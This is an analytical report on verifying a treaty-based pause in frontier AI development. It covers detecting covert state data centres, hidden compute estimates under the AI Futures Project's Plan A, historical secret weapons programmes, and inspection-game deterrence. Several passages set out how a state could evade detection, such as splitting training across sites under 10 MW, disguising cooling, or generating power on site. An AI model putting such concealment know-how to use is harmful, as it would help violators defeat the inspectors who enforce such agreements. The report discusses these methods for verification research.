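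Heat shows that machines are running but not what they are computing. In December 2025, the satellite's operator published a thermal image of working equipment at one of the largest data centres in the United States (SatVu, 2025). The site, in Rockdale, Texas, belongs to a bitcoin miner. Scher and Thiergart think ordinary images are also unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other kinds.

### How the signs fade with size

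Koopmanschap and Barten consider how easy it would be to find facilities of four sizes, first if nobody is hiding them and then if somebody is. They assume that each H100e needs about one kilowatt.

| Size | Power | Visible cooling | If nobody hides it | If somebody hides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | 100 MW | Extensive outdoor equipment | Detectable | Difficult to hide, but not impossible |
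| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly detectable | Could well escape notice |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital | Much harder to detect | Easy to pass off as an ordinary building |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | No distinctive sign | Hardly needs hiding |

Cooling accounts for most of the difference in how easily sites of 10,000 and 1,000 H100e can be found. A 10 MW facility fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling equipment that is normally economic only above 5 to 10 MW. In a US government survey, 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres had a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is worth investigating. A 1 MW site can use the same chillers as a hotel or supermarket, and a 0.1 MW site fits in a 12-metre shipping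 container.

The survey figures also suggest that an owner could hide a 10 MW site by putting the chips in a corner of a big factory, where cooling towers are much less suspicious. If every such site has cooling towers, seeing them on a small building multiplies the odds that it is a data centre by about 33 (100 ÷ 3), compared with only 2.3 (100 ÷ 43) for a very large building. A trained analyst would do somewhat better than these ratios imply, because a data centre's towers are taller than the small rooftop units on many commercial buildings.

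Power records also become less useful for smaller data centres. Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated in 2023, with 70% confidence, that the world had 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, and thought the true number was probably higher. From their figures, Koopmanschap and Barten infer that between 1,325 and 30,000 exceed 1 MW. Many other businesses use power steadily. The United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW, as well as smelters, paper mills and chemical plants. At 0.1 MW, a data centre's consumption looks like that of millions of American businesses with refrigeration or round-the-clock operations.

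Utility records are a weak safeguard against a covert state project, because the utility presumably answers to the same government. An owner can also keep its consumption out of these records by generating its own power, which Koopmanschap and Barten consider relatively straightforward at any scale. But generating 100 MW on site usually takes rows of gas turbines with exhaust stacks, which are easy to see from the air. An old smelter would be a better hiding place, because it already has a large substation and a history of heavy, steady power consumption.

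Detecting a hidden site from its network traffic or vibration is harder. The heaviest traffic in a training run stays on the cluster's internal network, which the operator can disconnect from the internet. Seismic sensors can pick up the vibration of fans and compressors, even at an underground site, but they have to be nearby. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore see them as a way to confirm a suspicion, and note that damping might hide the vibration. Scher and Thiergart would also use geophysical methods to detect the digging of an underground site.

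A state could also put chips on the seabed, but Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser consider this less likely than an underground site or a disguised industrial building (*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, 2026). They expect an underwater site to be easiest to spot while ships are installing or maintaining it.

### The 10 MW limit

The idea that satellite detection works down to about 10 MW is based on one test. In 2025 Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, published a classifier that tries to recognise data centres in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every facility in the sample above 10 MW and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

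Koopmanschap and Barten do not give the sample size or the number of false alarms, so the perfect score above 10 MW is hard to interpret. If the sample had only ten large sites, finding all of them would be compatible (at 95% confidence) with a true miss rate of up to 26%. With 100 large sites, the upper limit would be 3%. The number of false alarms matters at least as much, since a program that flagged every large building would also find every large data centre.

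The limit could also be well below 10 MW. If the classifier missed every site under 10 MW and the largest miss was 3.2 MW, the sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the results fit a limit of 4 MW about as well as one of 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single open analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

Chips are also becoming more efficient, so over time more computing can be hidden below a given detection limit in megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten class a site with 10,000 H100e of computing capacity as mostly detectable, but with GB200s it would need only about 7.5 MW, less than any site the classifier found.

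Testing a classifier on known data centres gives only weak evidence that it can find hidden ones. The test requires sites whose location and capacity are on record, and these tend to be conspicuous. Their owners also had no reason to avoid standard designs. In a fairer trial, analysts would search an unfamiliar region and then compare their finds with the utility's full customer list, which would reveal both missed sites and false alarms. To measure the effect of concealment, a second team would have to disguise some of the sites beforehand.

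### Mapping known data centres

Epoch AI's map of large data centres is a much bigger exercise, but Epoch AI usually learns of sites from news reports, company announcements, social media and other databases, then uses satellite images to find the exact location. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, researchers searched images of the county for freshly cleared land. They recognised the buildings by their resemblance to an Amazon site in Indiana. The developers of a covert project would not announce it and could avoid copying a known design.

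Researchers sometimes find sites by chance. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre in Ohio, they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites in the same business park.

The map covered about 15% of the world's AI compute in November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI put the share at 46%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The increase suggests that many sites were missing because nobody had looked for them yet. However, the share covered is not the probability of detecting a hidden data centre. Epoch AI warns that many data centres below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of compute.

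Once Epoch AI has found a site, it estimates the power from the cooling equipment. At Google's site in Omaha, one building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI's model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure implied by a permit. Where Epoch AI had other reference values, such as the number of chips, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of those values. That comparison overstates the model's accuracy a little because Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the same reference data. Epoch AI expects a typical estimate of computing power supply to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

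Misidentifying equipment can cause a far larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Converting power into compute adds more uncertainty. Epoch AI often infers the type of chip from what the owner was buying at the time, but a covert project would have no published purchases to consult.

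Some large sites lack the most useful sign, visible cooling equipment. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet it can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less viable as chips are packed more densely. But if a commercial building can lack visible cooling by accident, a state could probably hide it on purpose, at least at a site of moderate size. Meta's Prometheus is also far from a standard template, since it is spread over weatherproof tents, rented facilities and conventional data centres.

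### Two case studies

The Federation of American Scientists tested how much a trained analyst could learn from images of two known sites. One was a 100 MW data centre that the developer Khazna was building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground, and a free satellite image from the day before confirms this. In April 2025 the company said the steel structures were complete. An image from less than three weeks earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the steelwork still looked incomplete in August. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures", but the images were a better guide to progress than the press release.

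The earliest image is more relevant to a search for hidden sites. In May 2024, five months before the announcement, it showed two fenced construction yards and temporary storage units. An analyst who came across the site then would have had no particular reason to suspect a data centre.

The other site was xAI's Colossus in Memphis, which has about 200,000 chips. The analyst identified three substations. The local utility had published planned capacities of 8 MW and 150 MW for two of them, and the third was about the same size as the 150 MW one, which suggested that it had the same capacity. The utility later confirmed 150 MW for the third substation, although the one used for comparison turned out to supply 142 MW. The estimate was good, but it depended on the utility's published figures.

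The estimate for the whole site based on cooling equipment had a much wider range, 200 to 500 MW. The published capacity was 300 MW. At 1,400 watts per chip, that range corresponds to 143,000 to 357,000 H100s. An inspector could use such an estimate to establish that a site was very large, but not to check a declaration to within 10%.

Images were more precise about outdoor equipment. The Federation of American Scientists reports that an aerial survey in spring 2025 showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus when xAI had permission for 15. A satellite image from October showed 12. A treaty inspector could count permitted equipment in the same way, but a specially commissioned flight found the extra turbines, and a state could refuse to allow one over a suspect site.

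The Federation of American Scientists concludes that satellite images are better for following known projects than for finding data centres from scratch, because even the largest buildings can look generic. Cost is another reason independent researchers start with tips. Commercial images start at about $15 per square kilometre, so a single pass over China's 9.6 million square kilometres would cost at least $144 million. A group of governments could afford that, and the major powers have their own satellites, but they would still have to decide which buildings to visit.

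### False alarms

Even an accurate search can produce mostly false alarms when hidden sites are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 candidate buildings are hidden data centres, and a search flags 90% of the hidden sites (its sensitivity) and 1% of the other buildings. It would find 9 hidden sites, miss one, and wrongly flag about 100 other buildings (9,990 × 0.01). Only about 8% of the flagged buildings would be hidden data centres.

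That would be an excellent result if inspectors could visit all 109 buildings. Scher and colleagues expect in-person inspection to settle most cases, since anyone inside a data centre can tell what it is. Small sites are harder to pick out because they have many more look-alikes. Among a million businesses that each use about 0.1 MW, a 1% false-alarm rate would mean inspecting 10,000 buildings that aren't data centres.

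A second sign can help a great deal. The table continues the example, assuming that the second method is as accurate as the first.

| Rule for flagging a building | Hidden sites flagged, on average | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sign | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| Both signs, independent errors | 8.1 | 1 | 89% |
| Either sign, independent errors | 9.9 | 199 | 5% |
| Both signs, but 50 of the 100 look-alikes always show both | 8.1 | 50 | 14% |

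If the errors are independent, requiring both signs removes nearly all the false alarms but misses about one more hidden site. Accepting either sign finds almost every hidden site but doubles the unnecessary visits. The last row shows how quickly the benefit disappears when both methods are wrong about the same buildings.

Koopmanschap and Barten treat visual detection and power monitoring as independent. That is reasonable for an office block, which may have large chillers but uses little power at night, but wrong for a bitcoin mine, which has the same cooling equipment, heat and steady power consumption as an AI data centre because it also uses its electricity for computing. Ordinary data centres would cause the same confusion. Adding a thermal image to a picture of the chillers does little to distinguish either from an AI data centre.

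Concealment also makes the two methods more likely to miss the same sites, because a state that disguises the cooling equipment is likely to hide the power supply too. The 90% sensitivity in the example would then be optimistic for either method. If each method caught only 30% of deliberately hidden sites and their errors were independent, requiring both signs would find fewer than one of the ten on average. Requiring both could therefore be the worst rule for catching a serious violator, even though it reduces false alarms the most.

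Evidence that does not come from the building's energy use is more likely to be independent. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the records of companies that supply data centres, which need many specialised components besides chips. If a supposed textile factory has ordered equipment that only a data centre would use, inspectors have a reason to visit it that would not apply to a real textile factory with a large chiller.

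### Training across several sites

Searching for large buildings works only if dangerous projects need them. Google DeepMind's DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, reduces the constant exchange of results that normally keeps a training run on one campus. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes and start again from a shared version.

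In 2025 DeepMind published an improved method, Streaming DiLoCo, which needs about 100 times less bandwidth. Clark explains in *Import AI 398* that it sends the model's parameters in portions, lets training continue during the transfer, and rounds the exchanged numbers to four bits. DeepMind simulated models of up to 100 billion parameters, but the largest it trained in these tests had 4 billion.

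*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a run of Decoupled DiLoCo, a later version of DiLoCo, that trained a larger model, with 12 billion parameters, across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. The model was as good as one trained at a single site. A breakdown at one site delayed the next exchange but didn't stop the whole run. If a covert project trained a model this way, inspectors who found and closed one site might only slow the training.

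According to *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026), a model trained with a fixed amount of compute gets worse as the number of separate groups of chips rises, or as the groups go longer between exchanges. Success with four regions therefore does not show that the method would work equally well with hundreds of small sites.

Training over the internet is also much smaller in scale. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* finds that the largest models trained this way used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier models like xAI's Grok 4. But Import AI (2026) reports Epoch AI's finding that the compute in decentralised runs has grown 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year and close in about five years. This extrapolates a long way from a few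 small projects, and the efficiency losses may well slow the growth before then.

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish training by communities of volunteers from training across several clusters, and say that policy debates often confuse the two. A covert state project would look more like training across several clusters, with a modest number of large sites and good connections between them. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* argues that companies could train frontier models this way, using sites of a few hundred megawatts each. Satellites could easily see sites of that size, but a state trying to avoid detection could make them much smaller.

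A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs about 140 MW. Divided among 16 sites, it would need less than 9 MW at each, below the size at which Clymer's classifier succeeded. With GB200s, ten sites of 7.5 MW would be enough. A search that reliably found everything above 10 MW would therefore limit the size of each hidden site but not the total size of the project.

Splitting the project creates other risks for the violator. If each of the 16 sites had an independent 10% chance of discovery in a year, inspectors would have an 81% chance of finding at least one. That site could lead them to the others through shared suppliers, staff or network connections. The operator also has to send some training traffic between sites, but a few gigabits per second of encrypted data would not be unusual for a large company, and a state could use its own fibre.

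The most extreme version would use very small groups of chips. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) simulates training over home-quality internet connections with no more than 16 H100e at each node, the size that Scher and colleagues' draft would leave unmonitored. Nodes that small would show almost no physical signs that a search could detect.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses the argument that distributed training could make frontier runs physically undetectable within a decade, and calls it the strongest sceptical position in the literature. How much this matters depends on the compute threshold. A secret run of 10²⁷ operations needs about 400 MW for 100 days, so it would require more than 40 sites if each stayed below 10 MW. At a threshold of 10²⁴, a violator would not need distributed training, because a few hundred H100s in one building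 would be enough.

### Whistleblowers and human intelligence

People who work on a secret project can reveal what satellites miss, such as the purpose of an ordinary-looking building. They might approach the inspectors, talk to a foreign intelligence service or give something away on social media. Koopmanschap and Barten expect whistleblowers to complement physical searches, but note that smaller facilities employ fewer people and leave fewer traces.

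Intelligence agencies do not publish how often their human sources find secret facilities, so this part of a detection estimate is a judgement, informed at best by the history of secret weapons programmes.

The size of the workforce could greatly affect the chance that a project is exposed. If each person who understands the project had an independent 0.5% chance of exposing it in a given year (an invented figure), the chance of exposure within a year would be 63% with 200 such people and under 10% with 20. Real chances would not be independent, since one frightening punishment could silence everybody and one corrupt manager could drive several people to talk.

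AI may change these odds. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, argues that human sources will become more important as AI makes technical surveillance cheap and spreads noise and disinformation. It also warns that counterintelligence services may use AI to predict where foreign officers will operate, which would make human sources harder to recruit and meet.

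Human sources have one advantage over searches by size. Dividing a project among 16 buildings may make each too small for satellites to detect, but it does not reduce the number of people needed to run the chips and probably increases it. The state's best response would be to tell the staff at each site as little as possible about the purpose of their work.

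## Modelled estimates of a secret state AI project

Past smuggling is a poor guide to how much compute a state could conceal, because a covert state project has a government's support, while smugglers have to hide from at least one government. Analysts have therefore tried to model how much a state could hide.

The most detailed attempt to model a secret state AI project is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published on 9 July 2026, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the nonprofit group. In the scenario, companies are on course to build superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at everything, in 2030, but the United States and China agree to "Plan A", which delays it until 2040. *AI 2040* presents this as a recommendation, not a forecast, but assumes that China would cheat if it would benefit from doing so.

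A supplement to the plan estimates what a covert project could do without being caught. The figures in circulation come from the authors' interviews and from online discussions where readers quote the supplement, which may be why the figures don't seem to match.

### From diversion to discovery

The estimate starts with how much AI compute China could divert by the start of the deal without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The 80% interval is 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute, assuming that China begins a competent effort one year before the deal and that the US government carries out the plan's policies competently. This is a fairly weak standard of secrecy, because American officials might strongly suspect that chips were missing, as they did with Megaspeed, and still be unable to prove it.

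Secret production could add to the stock later. Plan A would put auditors in chip factories to prevent this, and Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, argues in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten) that controlling the supply is easy. Control may become harder. A reader replying to the AI Futures Project cited a Reuters report that former engineers of the lithography company ASML had built a prototype of its most advanced kind of machine in a high-security Shenzhen laboratory. The prototype had not yet produced a working chip, and the Chinese government's target for doing so was 2028.

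In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview from July 2026, Kokotajlo describes a side branch of the scenario in which the Chinese Communist Party builds its project underneath a hydroelectric station. The team worked out how much power the project would need and how the smuggled chips would reach the site. In this branch, the project has about 500,000 H100e, which would draw about 700 MW with H100s, 375 MW with GB200s, and less with 2029 chips. Satellites start to miss ordinary data centres only at much smaller sizes, so the project would depend on its disguise and private power supply to stay hidden.

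The diversion estimate of 0.1% to 1.4% describes what China might start with. It leaves out discovery after the deal begins, which is a separate step, so it doesn't show how much China would still have five years later.

### Reconciling the figures

The table converts the main figures to H100e using the scenario's world total at the start of 2029, about 200 million H100e.

| Figure | What it describes | Equivalent in H100e |
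|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1.4% of world compute | What China could divert before the deal without unambiguous evidence | 200,000 to 2.8 million |
| 1.5 million H100e | Median for the covert project, before later detection | 1.5 million (0.75% of the total) |
| 500,000 H100e | The project in the hydroelectric branch | 500,000 (0.25%) |
| 98.5% tracked | Existing chips that the two governments could locate | 3 million untracked |
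| 99% in large data centres | Compute that owners could easily declare | 2 million elsewhere |

The median of 1.5 million looks a little high for the interval. For a range this lopsided, one would expect a median near the geometric mean of the two ends, which is about 0.37% of world compute, or 750,000 H100e. The most likely explanation is that the estimate is for early 2030, when the pause takes full effect. If compute keeps growing as fast as the scenario implies, the world would have about 430 million H100e by then, and 0.37% of that is 1.6 million.

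The 500,000 figure is the size of the project in one scenario. It falls inside the interval but is only a third of the median, so the scenario shows a smaller project than the authors expect from a competent effort.

The 98.5% figure comes from Alexander, whose post applies it first to all existing chips, as the share the governments could track down, and later to China's chips alone. If China held a tenth of the world's compute, roughly its share today, the untracked 1.5% would be 300,000 H100e of China's chips, compared with 3 million of the world's. The larger number fits the supplement better, since it is just above the top of the 80% interval, so "98.5% tracked" describes something close to the bad case. If China held the same tenth, a hidden stock of 1.5 million H100e would be 0.75% of the world's chips but one in every 13 of China's, which makes hiding it sound a good deal harder.

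Kokotajlo's 99% is the share of compute in large data centres. The other 1% is in laptops, start-ups and small server rooms whose owners mostly aren't hiding anything, so it is not an estimate of diverted compute. One reader also quotes the plan as giving 99.99% confidence that 99.9% of compute "was verified". That figure probably refers to checks inside declared data centres, because it would contradict the diversion interval if both covered all the world's chips.

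Even the low end of the interval, 200,000 H100e, is twice the size of the usual example of a large hidden cluster. The median is more than double Epoch AI's central estimate of all the AI compute smuggled into China through 2025, and it matches the largest data centre known today.

### What is modelled and what is judged

The power needs of a given number of chips can be calculated, but estimating the share that China could divert requires judging how well two governments would perform in a contest that has never taken place. The upper end of the interval is 14 times the lower end. AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a follow-up post on open research questions, says that many team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that substantial uncertainty remains.

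Estimates of the chance of later discovery are also judgements. *AI 2040* considers it very likely that someone would detect a project of 500,000 H100e. A critic of the plan puts the chance that espionage would expose a covert project at over 70%. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concludes that an evader would be "highly unlikely" to keep a distributed operation secret. None of these estimates specifies a time period, although a 70% chance of discovery over two years would imply much more effective detection than the same chance over twenty. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogues 28 ways to check compliance, including a group for finding covert projects, but ranks them by an informal assessment of costs and benefits. Nobody has measured how often any of them would work against a state.

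The team has a quantitative model of how much a shortage of compute slows AI research. The team's best guess is that with a tenth of the compute, the final stretch to superintelligence, in which AI systems do the research themselves, would take six times as long (80% interval 3.5 to 8). In August 2026, Kokotajlo told Lawfare that a tenth of the compute would make research about three times slower, which is below the team's interval.

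The gap between three and six compounds with each tenfold difference in compute. Kokotajlo estimates that a hundredfold difference in compute means about a tenfold difference in speed, which is the factor of three applied twice. The table makes the same calculation for a covert project, comparing its compute with the roughly 100 million H100e that the scenario's legal projects devote to research in 2029. It shows how long the covert project would need, without outside help, to do work that the legal projects could do in a year.

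| Hidden compute | Shortfall against 100 million H100e | Years needed at 3× slower per tenfold cut | Years needed at 6× slower per tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 H100e | 200-fold | 12 | 62 |
| 1.5 million H100e | 67-fold | 7 | 26 |
| 2.8 million H100e | 36-fold | 5 | 16 |

This is a rough extrapolation, since a figure for a tenfold cut may not hold for a 200-fold one, but it shows how heavily the result depends on one uncertain number. Alexander reports the team's calculation that a hidden project would need somewhat more than a decade. With the uncertain number at six, the team's best guess, every row of the table is consistent with that calculation. At three, a project of median size would finish in seven years, before the agreement expired.

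The hydroelectric branch also takes less time than the 62 years in the table. One reader calculated from this branch that the project would reach superintelligence in about 2044, some 14 years after the pause. The team's full model must therefore allow for some outside help, presumably better algorithms.

### Whether a small share is dangerous

The argument depends on how much compute a covert project has relative to the legal projects. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a covert project with a tiny share of the world's compute would be too slow to overtake the legal ones. He thinks it would pose little threat for a couple of years, though over decades it could do "all sorts of things".

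Critics focus on the absolute amount of compute. At 40% utilisation, a stock of 1.5 million H100e could complete a training run of 10²⁷ operations, the highest of the proposed limits, in 19 days, and would pass the strictest limit, 10²⁴, in under half an hour. One reader compared the stock with the human brain, which by a common but very uncertain estimate performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second. By that estimate, the project would have the computing power of more than a million brains, and the reader saw no reason why that should be too little to invent a superintelligence.

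Both sides have a point, because the danger depends on what the legal projects are doing. Under Plan A they keep growing, so a covert project has to catch up with rivals that are still advancing, whereas if they had all stopped, it could catch up just by continuing. The AI Futures Project accepts this in its reply to a proposal to dismantle the chip industry, saying that 100,000 hidden chips would give little strategic advantage under Plan A but might give a real one during a long shutdown. By 2040, a project that had made its algorithms ten or a hundred times more efficient might be only a few years from automating AI research.

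The critic who made that proposal thinks instead that a secret AI would be more dangerous under Plan A. The world would be full of data centres and robots, and a state that secretly built a smarter AI could put it in charge of them. Without them, the same AI would have to start by building factories, which other governments could see and bomb. This seems right, but it assumes that other governments would recognise the threat while they could still act on it.

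Algorithms are the harder problem for Plan A. It requires companies to publish their research so that everyone can check it, but a covert project could read it too. If published research doubled the useful work of every chip each year, then after about six years a hidden 1.5 million H100e could do what 100 million did at the start. At Ho's tenfold rate, this would take about two years.

The team would let AI improve mainly through more compute and hold back algorithmic progress, because algorithms leak and compute doesn't. Where algorithms do improve, the team would favour ones that work well only at very large scale, since these would help the legal projects and be nearly useless to a covert one. It also expects publication to discourage algorithmic research, because a company could no longer profit from keeping a discovery to itself. But according to one reader, a member of the team has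 since conceded in a podcast that the discouragement would have to come mostly from regulation.

Besides using published research, a covert project could steal the weights of a legal model or copy the model's abilities by distillation. The AI Futures Project lists both as open problems, and its timetable relies on the two governments eventually agreeing about whether they can prevent theft. The covert project could also rediscover a forbidden algorithm on its own. How likely that is depends on how many large experiments such discoveries require, another question the team says it would like someone to investigate.

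Kokotajlo replies more generally that if a covert project could reach superintelligence in two years on a fraction of a percent of the world's compute, then the leading companies, with vastly more, could get there in a few months. Anyone who fears small hidden projects should therefore fear having no agreement even more. This is a good argument for preferring an imperfect agreement to an open race, but it doesn't show that the agreement would hold. If progress really depends so little on compute, both the agreement and the race could end badly.

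A covert project would also lose compute as its chips wore out. The critic of Plan A notes that AI chips seem to last about five years in use. If a project lost a tenth of its chips each year and could not replace them, 1.5 million H100e would shrink to about 520,000 in ten years. A project that needed decades would probably also need a secret chip factory.

### Secret weapons programmes

The history of illegal weapons programmes is the nearest thing to evidence on how long states can keep such secrets. The dates below are approximate, because it is often unclear when a programme began or when outsiders went from suspecting it to knowing about it.

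| Programme | Began | Exposed | Years hidden | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's uranium enrichment | 1981 | 1991 | 10 | Defeat in war, then inspections and a defector |
| Iran's centrifuge programme | 1985 | 2002 | 17 | An exiled opposition group named the Natanz site |
| Iran's Fordow enrichment site | 2007 or earlier | 2009 | 2 or more | Western intelligence |
| Soviet biological weapons under the 1972 ban | 1973 | 1989 | 16 | A defector |

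Iraq is the most worrying case for anyone who relies on inspections. It started its nuclear weapons programme after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor, and some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, a nuclear complex that international inspectors visited regularly. The inspectors checked the material Iraq had declared and had no right to enter other buildings. When the Gulf War began in January 1991, American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list, but inspectors later found more than 20. Inspectors in Iraq had far stronger powers after the war, yet Iraq did not admit to its offensive biological weapons programme until 1995.

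The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, which suggests that a large staff doesn't guarantee a leak. An early clue came in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and outside experts argued about that explanation for years. The West learned the scale of the programme only when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

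Fordow is the encouraging case because American officials said they had known about the site for several years before they announced it, and Iran had not started enriching uranium there when they did. But by then Iran had already been caught at Natanz, and foreign intelligence services were watching it closely.

The first, second and fourth programmes stayed hidden for a combined 43 years. Three discoveries in 43 years is about a 7% chance of discovery per year. As with the smuggling cases, the true rate was probably lower, because the list contains only programmes that were discovered. If two others had each run for 15 years and were still secret, the rate would be three discoveries in 73 years, or about 4%. Nobody knows how many such programmes exist. The list also omits false alarms. The worst was the American case for invading Iraq in 2003, which was based on weapons programmes that no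 longer existed.

There are reasons to expect an AI agreement to detect secret projects better than these earlier agreements did. The treaty the Soviet Union signed had no inspections, and the inspectors in Iraq before 1991 saw only what the government declared. Under Plan A, auditors would be in data centres and chip factories from the start, and both governments would presumably aim much of their intelligence effort at each other's chips.

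### How detection adds up over years

A modest yearly chance of discovery becomes a large one if the project has to stay hidden for long. If the chance is the same every year, the probability that a project remains undiscovered is:

**chance still hidden after n years = (1 − yearly chance of discovery)ⁿ**

If a project has a 20% chance of being detected each year, it has an 80% chance of staying hidden for one year, 64% for two, and about 33% for five. The table compares this with the 7% from the historical list. In the last column, half of all projects are careless and have a 35% yearly chance of being detected, while the other half are well hidden and have a 5% chance.

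| Years since the start | 20% a year | 7% a year | Half at 35%, half at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 93% | 80% |
| 5 | 33% | 70% | 44% |
| 10 | 11% | 48% | 31% |
| 15 | 4% | 34% | 23% |

The mixed column starts at 20%, like the first column, but falls much more slowly. Inspectors find the careless projects early, and after five years 87% of the projects still undetected are well hidden, so the chance of finding one of them in the sixth year is only 9%. An inspectorate that did well in its first few years could easily become too confident about the rest.

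Other things could raise the yearly chance of detection. Another reader of the AI Futures Project's plan argues that hidden compute would tend to shrink during a long pause, because officials and staff change, any of them might have second thoughts, and foreign intelligence work accumulates. In the AI Futures Project's own scenario, reliable lie detectors and AI auditors that can inspect a site without revealing its secrets leave both governments very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists. The group thinks such lie detectors are about two-thirds likely under Plan A, so a verification regime can't count on them yet.

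A covert project's chance of finishing in secret depends on these survival rates and on how long the work takes. With 1.5 million H100e, a project would take 26 years on the team's best guess about compute, and at a 20% yearly chance of discovery it would have a 0.3% chance of finishing in secret. If Kokotajlo's looser figure is right and the project needs only seven years, that chance rises to about 20%. At the historical discovery rate of 7% a year, the chances are 15% for the 26-year project and 60% for the seven-year one. Leaked algorithms would raise all of these chances by shortening the work, and a project that inspectors did find could still finish if nobody stopped it.

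## Inspection games and how much detection deters cheating

A government deciding whether to start a covert project will consider how likely it is to be caught, so inspectors can deter some cheating even if they could not find all of it. Inspection games are mathematical models of this situation. The inspector has limited means of checking, and the inspectee has agreed to follow a rule but may gain by breaking it. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) dates the first serious work to the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned studies of treaty inspections. Researchers have since applied the models to tax audits, smuggling patrols and ticket checks on trains.

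### The deterrence condition

Set the value of complying at zero. Undetected cheating gains the inspectee G, and detected cheating loses it L. If the detection probability is p, cheating is worth (1 − p) × G − p × L on average. This is zero or less when:

**p ≥ G ÷ (G + L)**

If the gain from cheating (G) is 10 and the loss from being caught (L) is 20, a detection probability of one-third is enough to deter cheating. If L is only 2, the required probability rises to 83% (10 ÷ 12). This threshold depends only on the ratio of L to G. It is 50% when the two are equal and 10% when the loss is nine times the gain.

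Both quantities are measured relative to compliance. If a violator keeps much of its gain after exposure, L is small. If an exposed violator is still better off than if it had complied, L is negative, the threshold rises above 100%, and no amount of inspection deters cheating.

The detection probability is the chance that inspectors visit multiplied by the chance that they recognise a violation when they do. If they notice a violation on only half their visits, they must visit two-thirds of the time to reach the one-third threshold, and they cannot reach the 83% threshold even if they always visit.

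### Why neither side settles on one choice

The deterrence condition takes the inspector's behaviour as given, but inspections cost money, and an inspector who trusts the inspectee would rather skip them. Suppose an inspection costs the inspector 1 and always reveals cheating. Undetected cheating harms the inspector by 100, and detected cheating harms it by 40 on top of the cost of the inspection. The table gives the inspectee's payoff first, with G = 10 and L = 20.

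| | Inspector visits | Inspector stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectee complies | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Inspectee cheats | −20, −41 | 10, −100 |

No cell in this table is stable. If the inspector always visits, the inspectee complies, so the visits are wasted and the inspector stops. The inspectee then starts to cheat, and the inspector resumes visits.

The only Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone, has both players choosing at random. The inspector must visit just often enough that the inspectee gains nothing by switching between cheating and complying, which is one-third of the time. The inspectee must cheat at a rate x that leaves the inspector equally indifferent. A visit costs 1 + 40x on average and staying away costs 100x, so x is 1/60. The general formula, when a visit always reveals cheating, is:

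**cheating rate = cost of a visit ÷ (harm from undetected cheating − harm from detected cheating)**

The cheating rate does not depend on the inspectee's gains and losses. Raising the penalty for being caught, L, from 20 to 90 cuts the inspection rate from 33% to 10%, but the inspectee still cheats one time in 60. Doubling the cost of an inspection doubles the cheating rate. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) traces the result about penalties to Tsebelis, who first applied inspection games to criminal justice.

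This result depends on the inspector checking less often when penalties rise. If a treaty, for example, fixes the inspection rate, harsher penalties do reduce cheating. The result also fails if the inspector collects the fines. In Avenhaus's model of ticket checks, the share of passengers who travel without paying equals the cost of checking one passenger divided by the fine. With a cost of €1.50 and a fine of €60 (invented figures), that share is 2.5%, and doubling the fine halves it.

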